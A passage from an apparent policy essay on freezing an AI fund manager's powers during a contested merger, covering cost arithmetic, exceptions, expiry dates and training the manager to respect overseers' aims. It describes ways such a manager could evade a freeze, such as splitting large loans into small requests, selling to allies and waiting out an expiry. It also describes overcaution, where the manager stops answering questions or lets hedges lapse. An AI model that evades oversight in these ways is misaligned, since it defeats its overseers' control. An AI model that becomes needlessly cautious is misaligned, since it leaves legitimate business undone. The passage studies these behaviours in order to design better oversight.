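Suppose a fault would cause $10 billion of harm. A narrow freeze costs $100 million and prevents half the harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a fault, p, exceeds 2 per cent. A freeze with limits on every power costs $2 billion and prevents nine-tenths of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 22 per cent. If overseers had only the broad version and put p at 10 per cent, they would do nothing, whereas the narrow freeze would have prevented an expected $500 million of harm for $100 million.

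If they can choose between the two, the broad freeze is better only when the probability is above about 48 per cent. A monitoring flag that is right 3 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, would justify the narrow freeze but not the broad one.

Much of the cost comes from losses that the manager can no longer limit. Suppose the fund has $50 billion of currency hedges that expire during the freeze. If the manager can't renew them and the currencies fall by 5 per cent, the fund loses $2.5 billion. A ban on selling shares can cost much less. Without a two-week freeze, a manager selling at a careful 20,000 shares a day would have sold only 200,000 of its 60 million shares in that time. If the price then fell from $40 to $30, those sales would have saved $2 million out of a $600 million loss.

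### Exceptions and an expiry date

These costs are a reason to make the limits on the other powers narrower and shorter, not to drop them. A rule in the SEC's *Regulation 13D-G* (1978) shows how a freeze can link two powers without stopping everything. When an investor that used the short disclosure form starts trying to influence control of the company, it may not vote its shares or buy more until ten days after it files the long form, though it may still sell. During that time it also may not buy shares in anyone who controls the company, which closes one indirect route around the freeze.

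Selling the fund's shares would need one more condition, because the manager could otherwise sell them to a supporter of the merger. If it had to sell through an anonymous auction, it could reduce a loss without choosing who gets the votes. Similarly, it could be allowed to renew existing hedges but not to take out a swap with a bank of its choice.

People would have to approve other exceptions. If the manager makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the overseers need about seven full-time reviewers. They also have to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. It seems sensible to let a hedge renewal go ahead and to refuse a loan of shares just before a record date. Reviewers should see the running total for each decision, since the manager could otherwise split a large loan into many small requests.

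An expiry date makes a freeze easier to order, because nobody has to argue for ending it later, but it also gives the manager a reason to wait. If the freeze ends on 30 June, directors friendly to the manager could move the record date to 1 July. The order should therefore last until the protected decision is over, but expire on a set later date unless the overseers renew it. Norway suspended its ethical exclusions until it had a new framework, and more than a year later it still had none.

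### Training a manager to respect the aim

All these rules are meant to restrain a manager that still wants what the freeze was supposed to stop. Developers could instead train it to respect the overseers' aim. In the leakage model, such a manager would lower its target and have no reason to use its other powers more. It could also recognise workarounds that the overseers did not foresee, and carry on with harmless business that a broad rule would block.

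Anthropic takes one version of this approach in the constitution it released in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A manager that accepted this reason would have grounds to comply with a freeze even when it was sure the merger was a good idea.

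It is hard to know whether the training has worked. In the workplace tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 never took the forbidden shortcut, but neither did GPT-5.5, which another company trained, so the result can't be credited to the constitution. The word "appropriate" also leaves room for judgement. If the finance ministry ordered a freeze and the legislature objected, the manager would have to decide whose oversight was appropriate.

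A manager could also become too cautious. It might stop answering companies' questions, much as BlackRock and Vanguard became quieter, or let a hedge expire because renewing it might look like a workaround. An approved way to ask the overseers whether an action is allowed would help.

Training therefore can't yet replace limits on what the manager can do, especially where a mistake would be hard to reverse, but it could allow lighter limits over time. Before each freeze, the overseers could tell copies of the manager what the freeze is meant to achieve and run them with the linked limits switched off. If the copies repeatedly kept their lending and trading at the baseline, the overseers would have some reason to try a narrower order, starting with companies where a failure would do little harm.
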